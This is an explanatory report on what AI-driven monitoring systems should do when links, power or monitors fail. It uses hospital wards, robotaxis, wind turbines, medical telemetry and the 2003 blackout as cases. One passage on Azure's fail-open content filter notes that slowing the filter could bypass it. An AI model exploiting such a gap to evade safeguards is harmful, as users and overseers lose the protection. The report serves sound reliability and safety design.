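Whether a slow link is a problem depends on the size of the data. If each set of readings on the invented ward takes up 200 bytes, the ward produces 5.8 megabytes a day. A single chest X-ray from the detector that Vo and colleagues used takes about 13 megabytes before compression (2,847 by 2,340 points at two bytes each), more than the ward sends in two days. On a link that carries one megabit per second, the X-ray needs nearly two minutes, while a minute's readings from all 20 patients need a thirtieth of a second. A clinic that reads images over a slow link therefore has a good reason to run the model on site. On the ward, the speed of the link hardly matters, and the reason to run the model on site would be that the link is down 5% of the time.

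The table uses the availability formula to show what the ward would gain from a local computer and a battery. It assumes that the computer would work 99% of the time, that the battery would raise the availability of the gateway's power from 97% to 99.9%, and that parts fail independently.

| Set-up on the invented ward | Availability | Hours off per day |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, no battery | 88.0% | 2.9 |
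| Cloud model, battery | 90.7% | 2.2 |
| On-site model, no battery | 92.2% | 1.9 |
| On-site model, battery | 94.9% | 1.2 |

About an hour a day remains off in every row because of gaps in the sensor data, which neither purchase affects.

The estimate in the second row is optimistic, because the battery adds no risk scores during a power cut that also stops the phone mast. The battery would still save the readings and avoid a restart. The on-site model gets the full benefit of the battery as long as everything needed to get its scores to the nurse is inside the building. That benefit would be lost if the nurse's tablet had to sign in through the internet.

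However, a local computer costs money, uses power, gives off heat and needs someone to update it, and a small one may have to run a weaker model. A cloud model avoids these drawbacks on site. Penda's engineers designed AI Consult so that they could switch every clinic to a better or cheaper model with one change.

A local model can be slightly weaker than the cloud model and still detect as many patients who are getting worse, because it is available more of the time. Suppose the cloud model, when working, detects 90% of these patients. It works 88% of the time, so it detects 79% of them overall. An on-site model without a battery works 92.2% of the time, so it has to detect 86% when working to do equally well. If the best model that fits on the local computer detects only 80%, the ward should stay with the cloud.

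Storms lower the recognition rate an on-site model needs to match a cloud system. In the earlier storm example, the cloud system was working for about 80 of every 100 emergencies, so it would recognise 72. An on-site model with a battery that kept it available 94.9% of the time through the storms would need to recognise only 76% of cases to match that. To choose well between the two, a hospital has to compare its outages with its emergencies. It can also buy both models and switch between them automatically, but it would then have to maintain two systems.

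### Storing readings until the link returns

*Store and forward* means that a device saves its data and sends them when it has a connection. *Assessing the functionality of a water-vending kiosk network with high-frequency instrumentation* describes a system in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in which sensors measured the water in the tanks of public kiosks every 40 minutes and a gateway sent the readings by satellite twice a day. If a tank ran dry just after an upload, office staff would not find out for up to 12 hours, a delay that would be far too long on a hospital ward.

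A careless version of this method can still lose data. The device should number and timestamp every reading, save it, send it, and delete it only when the server confirms that it has arrived. The server can then use the numbers to identify missing readings and request them. The river sensors lost 1,716 readings because they had no such system, and the study suggests adding one through a software update.

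Memory is cheap and a week of readings takes up only about 40 megabytes, so the ward could store a lot. After a six-hour outage, the gateway would have 7,200 sets of readings to send, which would take about 12 seconds at one megabit per second. Images take much longer. The X-ray detector in Viet Nam can hold 100 images, more than it can take on two battery charges, and sending them all at that speed would take about three hours without compression. When the queue is long, the device should send the newest data first, since a clinician needs the current reading more than the one from six hours ago.

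Someone could steal the device and the patient data stored on it, but encryption removes most of that risk. The device also needs a clock that keeps time through a power cut, or the stored readings will carry the wrong times. Built-in memory is safer than a removable card because frequent downloads can damage the delicate card slot, as happened to some slots in the air-pollution study. The software must not show old readings as if they were current, which requires separate rules.

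### Sizing the battery

Suppose that the ward's gateway and router together use 60 watts and that the hospital wants them to run for 6 hours without mains power. They need

60 watts × 6 hours = 360 watt-hours.

The battery has to be larger than this. Draining a battery completely shortens its life, so the hospital plans to use only 80% of its charge. Converting the battery's output to the voltage that the equipment needs wastes about another 10%. The required size is therefore

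360 ÷ (0.80 × 0.90) = 500 watt-hours,

or about 42 ampere-hours for a 12-volt battery. The same calculation gives the battery cost of moving the model on site:

| Equipment on the battery | 6 hours | 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and router (60 watts) | 500 Wh | 2,000 Wh |
| The same with a small computer for the model (100 watts) | 833 Wh | 3,333 Wh |
| The same with a powerful graphics processor instead (360 watts) | 3,000 Wh | 12,000 Wh |

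If the hospital buys the 500 watt-hour battery and later adds the graphics processor, the battery will run the system for one hour instead of six. The number of hours the battery needs to cover should be based on the site's own log of power cuts. If most cuts last a few minutes, a much smaller battery is enough, and covering the rare day-long cut may cost more than paying extra nurses for that day.

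Batteries often run for less time than calculated. The X-ray machine in Viet Nam produced only 42% of the number of images stated in its manual, and a ward battery with the same shortfall would last two and a half hours instead of six. Batteries also lose capacity with age. One that has lost a fifth of its capacity runs the ward's equipment for 4.8 hours, so a hospital that wants six hours throughout the battery's life should buy about 625 watt-hours. The only reliable check is to disconnect the mains power while all the equipment is running and nurses are ready to take over, and time how long the battery lasts. Repeating this test once a year shows when to replace the battery.

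Recharging can be the tighter limit on a site with several cuts a day. A six-hour outage takes 400 watt-hours out of the battery. If the power then returns for only four hours, the charger has to deliver at least 100 watts to the battery while the mains also supplies the 60 watts the equipment is using. A small charger that needs ten hours would leave the battery partly empty at the start of the next cut, and emptier at each one after that. The charger also has to accept poor voltage, or it would rarely charge on a supply like that of the Nigerian health facilities.

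Someone should label the battery's sockets, too. A kettle uses about 2,000 watts, more than thirty times as much as the gateway and router.

### Accepting or rejecting poor inputs

The Thai model's strictness was useful. When a model refuses a blurred photograph, everyone knows that the patient has no result, but if it accepts the photograph and misses the disease, the error goes unnoticed. However, refusals also led to travel and lost work for patients in Thailand.

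Better inputs are usually the cheapest remedy. A lamp, a curtain or a darker room may make more photographs usable than a new model would. The next cheapest is to have a person look at the images the model rejects. If a clinic photographs 100 patients a day and gets no result for 20 of them, a specialist who spends two minutes on each of those 20 images can review them remotely in 40 minutes. If that settles 12 of the cases, it saves 12 patients a journey. The clinic still needs a connection to send the images, but a slow one is enough because the specialist can read them that evening.

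Lowering the image-quality threshold adds no running costs but is harder to justify. More patients get a result, and some of those results will be wrong. Only a comparison with specialists' readings of the same images can show how many, and the images have to come from the site itself. The tuberculosis software coped with the portable machine's poorer pictures, but that is little evidence that a different model would cope, or that the same model would cope in a darker room.

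### Keeping paper records

Paper records need no power, but keeping them can make the digital system they back up harder to use. *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system* (2026) evaluated a language-model tool for diabetes and high blood pressure in 10 health facilities in Kiambu County, Kenya. The main obstacle identified in interviews with staff was that the facilities kept paper records in parallel, so busy clinicians had to enter everything twice. The study recommends replacing the paper records.

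That goes too far for a site with daily power cuts, which can avoid most of the double work by using paper only during outages. If nurses on the invented ward make six rounds a day and take two minutes to copy each patient's vital signs, copying everything takes four hours a day. The whole ward is without scores for about two hours a day, so copying only during those hours takes about 20 minutes on average. The hospital still has to keep printed charts where staff can find them in the dark, and someone has to type in the entries afterwards. Each chart needs a space for the time of the measurement, or the typed record will be in the wrong order.

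### Arranging local repair

The yearly downtime from breakdowns is the number of breakdowns multiplied by the time each repair takes. A hospital can often shorten repairs more easily than it can prevent breakdowns. Suppose the ward's gateway breaks twice a year. If a technician has to bring a new one from the capital and takes ten days each time, the ward loses 20 days, or 5.5% of the year, which is more than it loses to the mobile link. With a spare on the shelf and a nurse or porter who can swap it in two hours, the ward loses four hours a year.

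Many field faults need little skill to fix. Someone local can push in a loose power connector, change a battery or clear spiders out of a tube, given a page of instructions and permission to open the box. Complex equipment is harder to repair locally. In the Ethiopian drought, the share of working handpumps rose roughly in line with the number of people using them. The pattern was less clear for motorised boreholes, possibly because it took longer to find people who could repair them. A site two days' travel from the nearest technician may do better with a simple gateway and a cloud model than with an on-site computer that nobody nearby can mend.

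Keeping a spare gateway requires a second unit, a few hours of training for the person who will swap it in, and training for a replacement whenever that person leaves. The spare also needs the same software updates and network settings as the one in use. Staff can make sure of this by swapping the two every few months, which also gives them practice.

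## Choosing what the system does when it cannot work properly

Even a well-prepared site will have outages, so someone has to decide beforehand what the monitoring system will do during one, and what will happen to whatever it monitors. There are five basic choices:

| Default | Where it suits | Main danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The activity can wait | Stopping may itself cause harm | A bank holds a transfer until its fraud check works again |
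| Continue unchecked | Stopping would do more harm than continuing | Nobody catches what the monitor would have caught | Nurses go on treating patients without risk scores |
| Hold the last setting | Conditions change slowly | The setting becomes less suitable as time passes | A heating valve stays where the AI left it |
| Continue under simple local control | The machine has its own sensors and rules | The simple rules miss some problems | A thermostat takes over the heating from the AI |
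| Ask a person | The decision needs judgement and can wait for an answer | Nobody answers in time | A remote operator decides whether a stopped robot may move |

A single outage can call for more than one of these responses. On the invented ward, for example, care continues but the risk scores stop. If the default is to ask a person, the system always needs a second default for when nobody answers.

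A system that holds its last setting needs a time limit, which a designer can often calculate by dividing the safety margin by the fastest rate at which conditions can change. Suppose an AI system sets a pump to supply 50 litres a minute to a building's water tank, matching current use, and then loses its connection. If use can rise to 60 litres a minute, the tank loses at most 10 litres a minute, so a reserve of 1,200 litres will last at least two hours. Something else, such as a float switch in the tank, has to take over within that time. The calculation assumes that the last setting was a good one. If the fault that cut the connection also corrupted the final command, the pump will hold the wrong setting for two hours.

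### Denying by default

In computer security, the standard choice has long been to refuse access. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* lists principles for deciding who may use what on a shared computer. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that the computer refuses access unless a rule expressly permits it. The paper credits E. Glaser with suggesting the idea ten years earlier.

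They argued that a system should list who is allowed in rather than who is banned, because mistakes in a list of permitted users are more likely to be noticed and corrected. If a programmer leaves someone off that list, the person can't get in and complains, and the programmer corrects it. Leaving someone off a list of banned users lets that person in, and perhaps nobody ever finds out.

This works because a refusal usually does little harm (the file can be opened later) and because the person refused can complain. Neither reason applies to a ventilator. A sedated patient who cannot breathe unaided will die within minutes if the machine stops, and cannot alert anyone. A ventilator that loses its link to a central monitor should therefore keep pumping and sound its own alarm. If the ventilator itself breaks down, a valve typically opens so the patient can breathe room air, but this helps only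 patients who can breathe unaided.

It is hard to say what refusing would mean for a moving car. Braking, steering to the verge and carrying on all have risks, and a car stopped in a fast lane is not as safe as a parked one. Doors can raise the same problem. An electric lock on a fire exit should release when the power fails, but a security engineer who applied the 1975 rule literally would keep it locked.

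The rule still suits much of what AI systems do. If an AI agent asks to delete a database while its monitor is down, the deletion can wait until the monitor is back. Before applying the rule in a new setting, a designer should check that refusing actions would do no harm for as long as the outage might last.

### Weighing stopping against continuing

A simple rule covers both the database and the ventilator. Stop if

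p × L > C

where p is the chance of harm if the activity continues without monitoring, L is the size of that harm, and C is the cost of stopping, including any harm that stopping causes. All the costs have to be in the same unit, for example thousands of dollars.

Suppose stopping a machine costs 1 and an accident would cost 5,000. If the chance of an accident during the outage is 0.1%, the expected loss from continuing is 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, which is more than the cost of stopping, so the machine should stop. If the chance is 0.01%, the expected loss is 0.5, and the machine should continue. The break-even probability is p = C ÷ L, where C is the cost of stopping and L is the loss from an accident. Here it is 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. Most people cannot estimate the chance of a rare accident precisely, but they may be able to judge whether it is above or below 1 in 5,000.

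If they can't, they should use the average of the plausible values. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should use 0.055%. That gives an expected loss of 2.75, so the system should stop. Because the higher value makes up most of the average, uncertainty about a rare but serious accident often favours stopping when stopping causes little loss.

The chance p should include only harm that stopping would prevent, so on a ward it leaves out illness that patients would have anyway. The cost C should also include harm to other people. A taxi company that counted only its own lost fares would set C far too low, because it would leave out the delay to drivers stuck behind its stopped cars and to any ambulance among them.

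The rule can be extended to more than two options by adding up the costs of each and choosing the lowest total. In this invented example, an AI camera that watches for people near a factory robot has failed:

| Option | Cost of the option | Chance of an accident costing 5,000 | Expected accident loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the robot | 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| Continue at full speed | 0 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 |
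| Continue slowly, with a light beam that cuts the power if someone crosses it | 0.3 | 0.005% | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Simple local control wins, but only if the factory installed the light beam before the camera failed. Otherwise the robot should stop.

One objection to this kind of sum is that it can justify exposing a few people to a high risk because stopping would be expensive for everybody else. Safety regulators deal with this by first setting a ceiling on the risk to any one person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that a worker should face, whatever the benefits. The rule then applies only to options that stay under the ceiling.

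### How the answer changes as an outage lengthens

The expected cost of running unmonitored and the cost of stopping can both grow with time. Suppose two hypothetical machines each have a 0.01% chance of an accident costing 5,000 for every hour they run unmonitored. The first is a chemical mixer. Stopping it ruins the batch, which costs 1 however long the mixer stays off. The second is a vaccine cold store where the AI monitors for refrigerant leaks. The store stays cold for four hours with the cooling off, after which vaccines worth 50 are lost.

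| Length of outage | Expected loss from continuing | Cost of stopping the mixer | Cost of stopping the cold store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 1 | 50 |

The best action can depend on how long an outage lasts, so a default should specify both what the system does and when it switches to something else. The mixer should run through a one-hour outage but stop for a three-hour one. The cold store should stop cooling during a short outage and keep cooling during a long one. In an eight-hour outage, switching the cooling off for the first four hours and on for the last four would cut the expected loss from 4 to 2.

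Usually nobody knows at the start how long an outage will last. Without a forecast, the mixer can keep running until the expected loss so far equals the loss from stopping, which happens after two hours, and then stop. In the worst case, the link comes back just after the mixer has stopped, and the total loss is 2 when it could have been 1. The loss is therefore never more than double what it would have been if the length of the outage had been known. Mathematicians call this the ski rental problem, after the skier who has to choose between renting and buying without knowing how many days the season will last.

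A log of past outages allows a better choice. At the Congolese health facilities that Vinci and colleagues measured, about half of the power interruptions that reached 13 minutes went on to last at least 81 minutes. Where outages follow a pattern like this, one that has gone on for a while will probably go on for much longer, although operators often expect a fault to clear at any moment.

The opposite mistake is to react to every brief interruption. If the monitoring failed twice a day for six minutes at a time, a mixer that stopped immediately each time would lose two batches a day. Running through both interruptions would have an expected daily loss equivalent to a tenth of a batch.

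### The Wuhan robotaxis

The clearest example of how stopping can be dangerous comes from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of its cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, a city in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides (The Next Web, 2026).

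Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that passenger Lu Guanggu's car stopped on a raised section of the Third Ring Road. Lu called customer service repeatedly and got no answer. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The doors opened, but Lu stayed inside because of the traffic. A trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours.

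Other passengers got help sooner. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one whose screen showed that staff would arrive within five minutes. Nobody had come after ten, so the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an operator within seconds and got out. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button several times, but the system hung up each time. That passenger phoned the company more than 20 times before anyone answered. Police said nobody was hurt, though videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting stationary robotaxis from behind.

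The cause is still not public. Based on preliminary findings, the police called it a system failure, which means little more than that the cars stopped for related reasons. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University whom Wang quotes, thought a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's central system more likely than a fault in the driving software. 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost their link to the cloud and that this triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping where they were. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the results of an investigation. In late July, Bloomberg reported that neither the government nor Baidu had explained the cause, and FintecDaily wrote in September that the company had still disclosed neither the cause nor what it had changed.

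The missing explanation matters because the lesson of the case depends on what failed. If the cars had only lost their connection and could still drive, stopping in a fast lane was a bad default, since they could have continued to a safer place. If the fault affected the driving software, an immediate stop might have been the least bad choice, because crossing two lanes to reach the verge with unreliable steering would be dangerous. Lu's account favours the first possibility. The car left the main carriageway once the emergency system responded, so it could apparently still move under control, at least with remote help. However, this account covers only one of a hundred or more cars.

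By late April, Chinese regulators had responded to the Baidu outage by halting new permits for driverless vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The halt prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new test projects or expanding to new cities. Three government agencies had also told local officials to review the safety of existing services. Reuters could not immediately verify the halt, and the ministries did not respond to questions (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony.ai and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally.

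Authorities began issuing permits again in some cities after the review ended in late June, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by early August customers could book them in three districts. The company therefore lost about four months of business in the city because of an outage that began one evening. The outage apparently also delayed the expansion plans of competitors whose cars had not stopped. An estimate of C based on one evening's lost fares would have left out nearly all of this.

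### When many machines stop at once

A safe stop can be the right response for a single car but create a new danger to the city's traffic when dozens of cars stop together, according to Chinese press analysis cited by 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태…자율주행 산업의 위기인가, 다음 단계의 시작인가*. This is partly because all the cars need rescuing at the same time.

Suppose a fleet has five recovery crews and each crew needs 20 minutes to clear a car. If 100 cars break down on different days, each blocks the road for 20 minutes, for a total of about 33 hours. If all 100 stop together, the crews clear five cars every 20 minutes and finish after 6 hours and 40 minutes. The average car then blocks the road for three and a half hours, for a total of 350 hours. That is more than ten times as much blockage, even before counting the crews' own delays in the traffic jam. A designer who multiplies C for one car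 by 100 will get far too low a figure for a simultaneous stop.

This is the common-cause problem again, but here all the machines share a safety response. Designers can reduce the problem by giving the cars a better place to stop, or by letting those that can still drive safely finish their trips and refuse new passengers. Both approaches require each car to operate without the central system for a few minutes.

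China's new safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told 唐 (2026), in *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标*, that a Level 4 car, which drives itself within set conditions without relying on a person to take over, should aim to stop in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. According to 数智研究社, the version that went forward for approval in June also required the car's own system to keep reasonable control when communications are unstable or remote help fails. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in June that models already approved would have until August 2028 to comply.

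Stopping in the middle lane of a ring road would not meet the aim that Sun described. But a safe area may not be available. A raised road may have no hard shoulder, and if a hundred cars are looking for somewhere to stop, the nearest lay-by will fill up quickly.

### Machines that kept running

Wind turbines show how well the other approach can work. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the US company Viasat. The German turbine maker Enercon used the network to monitor and control its turbines remotely. About 5,800 of them in Germany and elsewhere in central Europe, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, lost contact with the company but kept generating electricity.

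They could do so because each turbine has its own controller, which measures the wind, adjusts the blade angle and shuts the turbine down in a storm. People used the satellite link to monitor the turbines and send commands remotely, but the turbines didn't need it to run from one minute to the next.

Programming the turbines to stop whenever the link failed would have been much worse. Continental Europe's grid operators keep enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. In a strong wind, stopping all the turbines at once could have removed more than three times that amount. Reconnecting them also took weeks, because the attack had overwritten part of the modems' memory and many modems needed replacing. If the turbines had stopped, they might have stood idle for much of that time.

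Running without remote monitoring had its own risks, which grew over the weeks. A worn bearing that an engineer would normally spot in the data could get worse unseen, and a turbine that shut itself down over a minor fault would need a visit from a technician instead of a remote restart. A sensible default is therefore for the turbine to keep running and for its operator to schedule inspections if the link stays down for more than a few days.

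On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. They broke into the substations that connect the farms to the grid and damaged the control equipment, in some cases by corrupting its built-in software. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, reported a month later that the farms had lost communication with the grid companies but kept producing electricity.

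The Polish attack also shows a limit of local control. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation. A local controller protects against a lost connection, but much less against someone who can reach the controller and change its instructions. While the farms were out of contact, the grid companies also could not have remotely ordered them to reduce their output, which is sometimes necessary when there is more electricity than the grid can carry.

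A car has a harder job than a turbine because it has to deal with other road users until it stops, while a turbine stays in one place and its controller mostly has to respond to the wind. For both, designers should ask what the machine must at least be able to do alone, and for how long. A robotaxi may only need to drive for a few minutes to somewhere safe, but a turbine has to manage alone for weeks.

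### A filter that lets requests through

Software that checks the output of other software also needs a default. Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, offers AI models with a content filter. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filter checks users' prompts and the model's replies for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and its default threshold is medium severity.

According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, a request would complete without filtering if the filter was down or could not finish in time. The response would then carry an error message in place of the filter's results. This is a deliberate fail-open design. The filter is now part of Foundry, and Microsoft publishes separate instructions for Foundry's classic and new portals, so buyers should confirm the current behaviour of the version they will use.

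The case for failing open is that nearly all requests are harmless. If the filter failed for an hour and the service blocked everything, every business that uses it to summarise documents or answer customers would have an outage, just to stop a small number of bad replies. The models are also trained to refuse harmful requests, so the filter is not the only protection. The error message also leaves the choice to developers, who can fail closed by writing a few lines of code that withhold any unfiltered reply. If Microsoft blocked the replies itself, developers who wanted to fail open would have no way to get them.

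The argument against this is that many developers may never write those lines, because the filter will almost always be working when they test their product. When the filter fails, their users will get unfiltered replies that look exactly like filtered ones. Skipping the filter whenever it is too slow may also create a security problem, because anyone who can slow it down can bypass it.

The decision rule leads to different choices for different products. Suppose one product summarises meeting notes. Without the filter, 1 reply in 100,000 does harm valued at 100, so the expected loss is 0.001 per reply. Refusing to produce a summary wastes time, a loss of 0.01, so the product should continue without the filter. Suppose another product chats with teenagers in distress, and 1 unfiltered reply in 1,000 does harm valued at 5,000. The expected loss is then 5 per reply. Silence could also hurt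 someone in distress, so the product should replace the reply with a fixed message that gives a helpline number. A fixed message helps less than a good reply, but if that loss is 1, blocking is clearly better.

Microsoft can't tell which of these products a request comes from, but the developer can. A cloud company could make every customer choose between failing open and failing closed before switching on the service, with no default. This would take each developer a minute and require even those who had never thought about the filter failing to consider it.

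## Detecting that the monitoring has stopped

Doctors sometimes send patients home with a heart monitor stuck to the chest, for example to find the cause of dizzy spells. Philips sells one that reports abnormal rhythms over the mobile network to a monitoring service, where technicians review them and notify the doctor if necessary. From July 2022 to July 2024, the service's software failed to pass some of these events to the technicians, including pauses in the heartbeat and ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal. *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. The number of reports doesn't show how many of these patients would have been unharmed if a technician had seen their events.

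### The path of a lost event

When a patient at home goes into ventricular tachycardia, a sensor in the patch records it and sends the data by Bluetooth to a phone supplied with the patch. Software on the phone recognises the abnormal rhythm and sends the event to the monitoring service. According to the user manual from Braemar (2024), the Philips subsidiary that makes the device, the phone alerts the patient if the electrodes come loose, a battery is low, the connection to the sensor is lost, or an event has been waiting to go out for more than 30 minutes. The sensor and the phone can each store several days of data, and they keep trying to send it until they succeed. Braemar wrote that this design guarantees against the loss of captured data.

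The events in the recall reached the monitoring service, but its own software then lost them. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) reports that a step called "Secondary Analysis" was switched off, so an unspecified percentage of events never went to a technician. It lists the cause as "use error", which suggests a wrong setting rather than a defect in the code, although the FDA can revise such findings until a recall closes.

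Neither the patient, the technicians nor the doctor had an obvious reason to suspect a fault. The patient's phone showed no warning because it had delivered the event. The technicians still had other events to review, and a doctor whose report listed no ventricular tachycardia would reasonably have concluded that the patient had none. The fault affected software versions 6.5 to 7.4, so it apparently survived several updates.

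Comparing the number of events received with the number that reached technicians would have exposed the failure. In an invented example, the software receives 1,000 events in a day, discards 20 as duplicates and passes 930 to technicians, leaving 50 missing. Braemar's manual warns that the analysis is not meant to be real-time, so a daily comparison would have been quick enough. One setting could affect so many patients because all 41,282 customers depended on a single copy of the software. For the same reason, one daily comparison would have protected all of them.

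Philips' *Statement On Mobile Cardiac Telemetry (MCT) Service and Event Diagnostic Service Recall* (2025) credits the discovery to "post market surveillance signals". Post-market surveillance means collecting complaints and other data about products already in use, so it often finds a fault only after it has affected patients. Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the end of the affected period, and offered to reprocess the old recordings. Doctors had to log in to a website and choose which patients to include. Any urgent event this found would appear in a summary report, without the usual notification, and Philips left it to doctors to tell their patients.

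### The alarm failure of 2003

The control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, lost all its alarms on 14 August 2003, shortly before a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarm software stalled soon after 2:14 p.m., apparently while processing a single alarm. The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements. Operators could have checked these screen by screen, but they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

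FirstEnergy's operators had several clues that their monitoring had stopped. A neighbouring company phoned at 2:32 p.m. about a line that had briefly tripped, but an operator dismissed the report without finding out why FirstEnergy's system had no record of the trip. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew flat lines, and nobody seems to have noticed.

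The computers sent automatic pages, but only to the IT staff, who didn't tell the operators. When the main server failed at 2:41 p.m., the stalled program moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff had the main server running again by 3:08 p.m. The startup checks showed every program running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen.

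An operator first told the IT staff about the missing alarms at 3:42 p.m., 88 minutes after the last valid one. ENR's *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid* and IT World Canada both report that flickering lights in the building had alerted people. By then three major lines had failed after touching overgrown trees, and ENR judges that it was too late to prevent the blackout half an hour later. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), however, found that cutting off 2,000 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron after the third line failed could have halted the cascade in northeastern Ohio. FirstEnergy had no adequate means of cutting that much.

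FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to tell operators that its alarms had failed. *TOP-010-1*, a later standard for grid operators, requires control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails. Such a monitor needs to check more than whether the alarm program is running, because that check alone would have found nothing wrong at FirstEnergy at 3:08 p.m.

### What each method would have caught

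Five methods of detection are in common use, and the two cases show how much they differ.

| Method | What it misses | Philips fault | 2003 alarm failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | A program that runs but does no useful work | Not detected | Detected only if the alarm program sent the heartbeat after finishing its work |
| Watchdog timer | A program that resets the timer but does its job badly | Not detected | Possibly detected, but restarting the server did not bring back the alarms |
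| Counts of events in and out | Events that never arrived, and events with wrong contents | Detected | Detected |
| Known test cases | Faults that affect only cases unlike the test | Detected if the test resembled the lost events | Detected at the next test |
| Independent watcher | Anything it does not measure | Detected only if it compared counts or sent test cases | Neighbouring companies saw a line trip and phoned, but an operator dismissed the report |

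None of the five shows whether a running model is receiving bad readings, which needs checks on the data itself.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

The gateway on the invented ward sends a heartbeat message every minute, and the tablet warns the nurse when the messages stop. The receiver has to raise the warning because a gateway that has failed may be unable to send one.

A warning after every missing message would soon annoy the nurses. If the network drops 1% of messages at random, one goes missing about 14 times a day, two in a row about once a week, and three in a row about once in two years. Waiting for three missing messages delays the warning by only a couple of minutes. In practice, losses tend to come in clusters, so three in a row usually means the connection has failed.

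A heartbeat tests only the route it travels. If the gateway sends it straight to the tablet over the ward's own network, it will keep arriving even when the mobile link is down and no patient has a new score. It should therefore go from the gateway to the cloud model and back to the tablet, as the scores do. It should also come from the part of the program that does the scoring, because a separate routine, which many programs use, can keep sending heartbeats for hours after the scoring has stalled. The program should send a heartbeat only when the model finishes a round of scoring, and include the number of patients scored and the time of the oldest reading used. The tablet can then warn the nurse if, for example, the model scored only 14 of the ward's 20 patients.

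A *watchdog timer* is a countdown, often on a separate circuit, that restarts a computer when it reaches zero. A healthy program keeps resetting the countdown, so it runs out if the program freezes. If the gateway's program normally takes two seconds to collect and forward a set of readings, and 20 seconds at its slowest, a limit of 60 seconds would leave a reasonable margin. With a limit of 15 seconds, the watchdog would restart a healthy gateway whenever it was busy. Each restart takes five minutes, so with three needless restarts a day the ward would lose 15 minutes of monitoring.

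Programmers can defeat a watchdog by accident. If a background routine resets the countdown every few seconds, the watchdog will never restart the computer, even when the rest of the program has stalled. The program should reset the countdown only at the end of a complete cycle of work.

Restarting doesn't always help. In 2003 the backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state, and FirstEnergy later learned that only a "cold reboot" of the whole system would have cleared the fault. If a corrupt message stalls the gateway, and the gateway reads that message again after each restart, it will keep stalling and restarting. The software should set aside the item it was working on when it froze. It should also alert a technician after, say, three restarts in an hour, because a watchdog that restarts a failing machine without telling anyone can hide the fault for months.

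### Counting events and sending test cases

To compare counts, the software has to account for every item it receives:

received = delivered + rejected + still waiting

The ward's sensors produce 1,200 sets of readings an hour. If the model scores 1,140 of them, rejects 36 for a recorded reason and has 4 waiting, then 20 are missing. Each end of the chain should keep its own count, because a faulty program that produces both counts may leave the same sets out of each. Numbering every set is safer still, because the totals would agree if 20 sets were lost and 20 others were accidentally duplicated.

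Some buyers can see only the output, for instance because a supplier runs the software. They can still compare each day's event count with the usual count, but small losses are hard to detect this way. If a service normally handles 1,000 events a day and they occur at random, the daily count will vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000) in either direction. A 10% loss removes 100 events a day, which stands out within a day or two. A 1% loss removes 10 a day and is still hard to distinguish from chance after a month. Real counts vary more, because of weekends and changes in patient numbers. Comparing numbered events can reveal the first one that goes missing.

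Counting won't show whether an alert reached a person or was correct. Checking both requires a proof test with a known case, which the ward could run automatically using an invented patient in "bed 21". Each morning the gateway sends a series of falling oxygen readings for this patient, and the tablet should sound an alert within two minutes. The nurse taps the tablet to confirm. If no tap comes, either the system has failed or nobody is responding to the tablet.

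The software must handle bed 21 like the other beds until the final screen, which labels it as a test. If a programmer sends test patients along a separate route to keep them out of the medical records, the test may check only that route. The label must also be hard to confuse with a real alert, so that a nurse doesn't dismiss a real patient's alert as the morning test.

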